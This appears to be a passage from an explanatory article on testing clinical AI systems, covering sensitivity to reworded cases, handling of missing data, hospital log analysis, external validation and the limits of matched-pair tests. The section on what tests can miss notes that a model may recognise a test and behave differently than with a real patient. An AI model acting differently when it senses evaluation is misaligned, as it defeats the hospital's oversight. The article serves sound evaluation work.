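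The re-examination used only 100 patient cases, so it could have missed modest effects of gender. It also does little to reassure a hospital, because a model that changes one answer in seven when somebody rephrases a sentence is responding to an irrelevant circumstance, whether or not it is biased. The comparison does change the remedy, because hiding the patient's gender from such a model would not make it stable.

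Zhang and Guo tested AI agents on mathematics and general knowledge questions, which they altered without changing the right answers. Rewording a question or substituting synonyms changed the agents' answers about 20 percentage points more often than reordering it, reformatting it or adding an irrelevant sentence. So a system that passes a test with reformatted questions could still fail one with reworded questions.

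A change that looks irrelevant to a tester may matter to a doctor, since a patient who sounds frightened may be more ill. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked ten physicians to judge the altered cases too, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The researchers then looked only at cases where the physicians' majority verdict had stayed the same. On those cases, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points after the changes, and the weakest of the five models fell by 14.2 points.

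The physicians' accuracy barely changed on these cases, mostly because the researchers had selected cases on which the physicians agreed with themselves. The fall in the models' accuracy is the useful result. The models also tended to recommend unnecessary care, and more so after the changes, whereas the 2025 study had found a shift towards too little care. The two studies used mostly different models, so a hospital can't assume it knows whether its own system will err towards too much care or too little.

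### When a key fact is missing

A system that takes account of context should also respond to missing information, but only when that information could change the decision. If the kidney result is missing, for example, the system should request the test or pass the case to a doctor.

*When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise with scoring rules that doctors already use. One of them, CHADS2, estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke. A total of two or more means high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure is at high risk whatever else is in the record, so the system should answer without asking for more information. A patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and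 stroke history are unknown, could have anything from one point to four, so the system should ask for the missing information first.

Watanabe and colleagues showed models a decided case and an undecided one and asked which contained enough information. They then added another relevant fact to the undecided case that still left it undecided. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 picked the wrong case 12.5% of the time before the addition and 23.3% after it. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 2 of 120 pairs before and 6 after, a difference that could be due to chance. The models' judgments of whether a case contains enough information seem to depend partly on how much information it contains.

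In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three models choose between making a diagnosis, asking for one more fact and handing the case to a clinician. They showed each model 50 invented patients four times, with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence. In 137 of the 200 situations, the models did not all choose the same action. Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had 75% of the evidence. Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for another fact in half of the cases when it already had all of the evidence.

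A hospital can track the same behaviour in its log if each entry marks missing inputs and records whether the system answered, asked or deferred. Suppose the kidney result is missing for 200 of 1,000 patients, and the system defers on 50 of those 200 (25%) and on 40 of the other 800 (5%). The system is evidently responding to the missing result. If it deferred on 25% of both groups, it would be cautious in general. The hospital should also count the wrong answers among the 150 patients for whom the system went ahead without the result, because waiting for the test might have prevented those errors.

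### What to look for in the log

A hospital can also use the experts' list of relevant circumstances to divide up the log, calculating the PPV and calibration separately for each site, for the months before and after a software change, and for groups such as patients on dialysis. It should choose a few divisions in advance. If it checked 20 groups in which nothing was wrong, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent problem.

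The log may also contain natural pairs, real patients whose records were alike except for one fact. If two patients in their seventies had otherwise similar results and medicines but one had much worse kidney function, the hospital can check whether the system treated them differently, without waiting for outcomes. Unrecorded differences between the patients can't explain a difference in the output, because the system receives only the recorded inputs, but they do matter when the hospital judges which output was right.

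Exact pairs are rare in records with dozens of facts, so a reviewer compares groups of similar cases. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) sets out a method for people who believe that an automated decision discriminated against them. The reviewer searches past decisions for the cases most similar to the complainant's, forms a control group and a test group, and compares how the system treated them. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025), a later paper, gives 30 as a common group size. The reviewer also needs a model of which facts influence which others. If a woman's income is lower partly because of discrimination, comparing her only with men on the same income would hide some of the effect.

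### Trials at unfamiliar hospitals

Testing a model at a new hospital changes many circumstances at once, including some nobody thought to list. With data from several hospitals, a developer can train the model on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital.

*Diagnostic Performance of Universal-Learning Ultrasound AI Across Multiple Organs and Tasks* (2025) reports an international contest in which one task was to sort breast tumours into four types. The entry that did best on familiar data had an AUROC of 0.61, which dropped to 0.47 at a hospital whose data none of the entrants had seen. The overall winner of the contest scored 0.51 there, so neither was better than guessing. A buyer who looked only at results on familiar data would have picked the first entry, even though its score fell further than the winner's.

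Finding the cause of a drop like this takes further analysis. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) recommends comparing the new hospital's patients with those in the training data and scoring the most similar ones separately. If the model does well on those, the drop comes from unfamiliar kinds of patient, and the hospital could have the model defer on them. If it does badly even on familiar kinds, the hospital may use different equipment or record things differently. In *External Benchmarking of Lung Ultrasound Models for Pneumothorax-Related Signs* (2026), a model trained at one site still did far worse elsewhere when the researchers kept only recordings from one type of probe, so differences in probe type could not explain the whole gap.

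Even if the model does well at the new hospital, matched pairs made from that hospital's cases can help catch shortcuts that work in both places.

### What the tests can miss

Testers can only vary the circumstances they think of. The researchers who found the asthma rule missed similar patterns in the same records. Testers who compare pairs of cases that differ in only one fact can also miss a fact that matters only in combination with another.

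Invented cases may be unrealistic. If a tester changes the kidney result to 24 but leaves every related blood test normal, the system may be right to give that number little weight. Starting from real records helps, but it takes a lot of them. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) searched 98,759 notes from real appointments for cases in which the patient's preferences mattered. Software flagged 69 candidates and extracted 22 usable cases, which physicians then checked.

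A model may also recognise a test and behave differently than it would with a real patient. Yang and Wu hid how much evidence remained, because a model could have used this to decide whether to ask. A hospital can go further by altering copies of recent cases and sending them through the same connection as live ones. It would have to label the copies in the log so that nobody treats an invented patient or includes one in the PPV.

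Success on one set of pairs is weak evidence of success on another. In *Green Shielding* (2026), removing the multiple-choice options lowered accuracy by 22% on one set of medical questions and by 4% on another. Stanford Medicine (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers", and some leading systems lost more than a third of their accuracy. Even within one set, a system that passes 60 pairs in a row could fail about 5% of similar pairs. The hospital also has to repeat the tests whenever the developer changes the model.

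### Using tests and logs together

A matched pair shows what the system would do if a fact were different. The hospital needs its log to find out how often that fact comes up, what staff do with the answer and what happens to the patient.

Suppose tests show that a system fails to lower the tramadol dose for 40% of patients whose kidney result is below 30. The log shows that the system advised on 500 tramadol prescriptions for such patients last year, so the hospital can expect about 200 wrong recommendations a year. If the log also shows that pharmacists corrected 150, about 50 patients got too high a dose, and the hospital can look up what happened to them. At a sports clinic with two such patients a year, the same fault would do much less harm.

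The hospital can also use the log to design new tests. If the system makes more errors at night, the log alone can't show whether the hour itself affects the predictions or whether patients who arrive at night are harder to assess. To find out, the hospital can rerun the night-time cases with only the recorded time changed to the afternoon.
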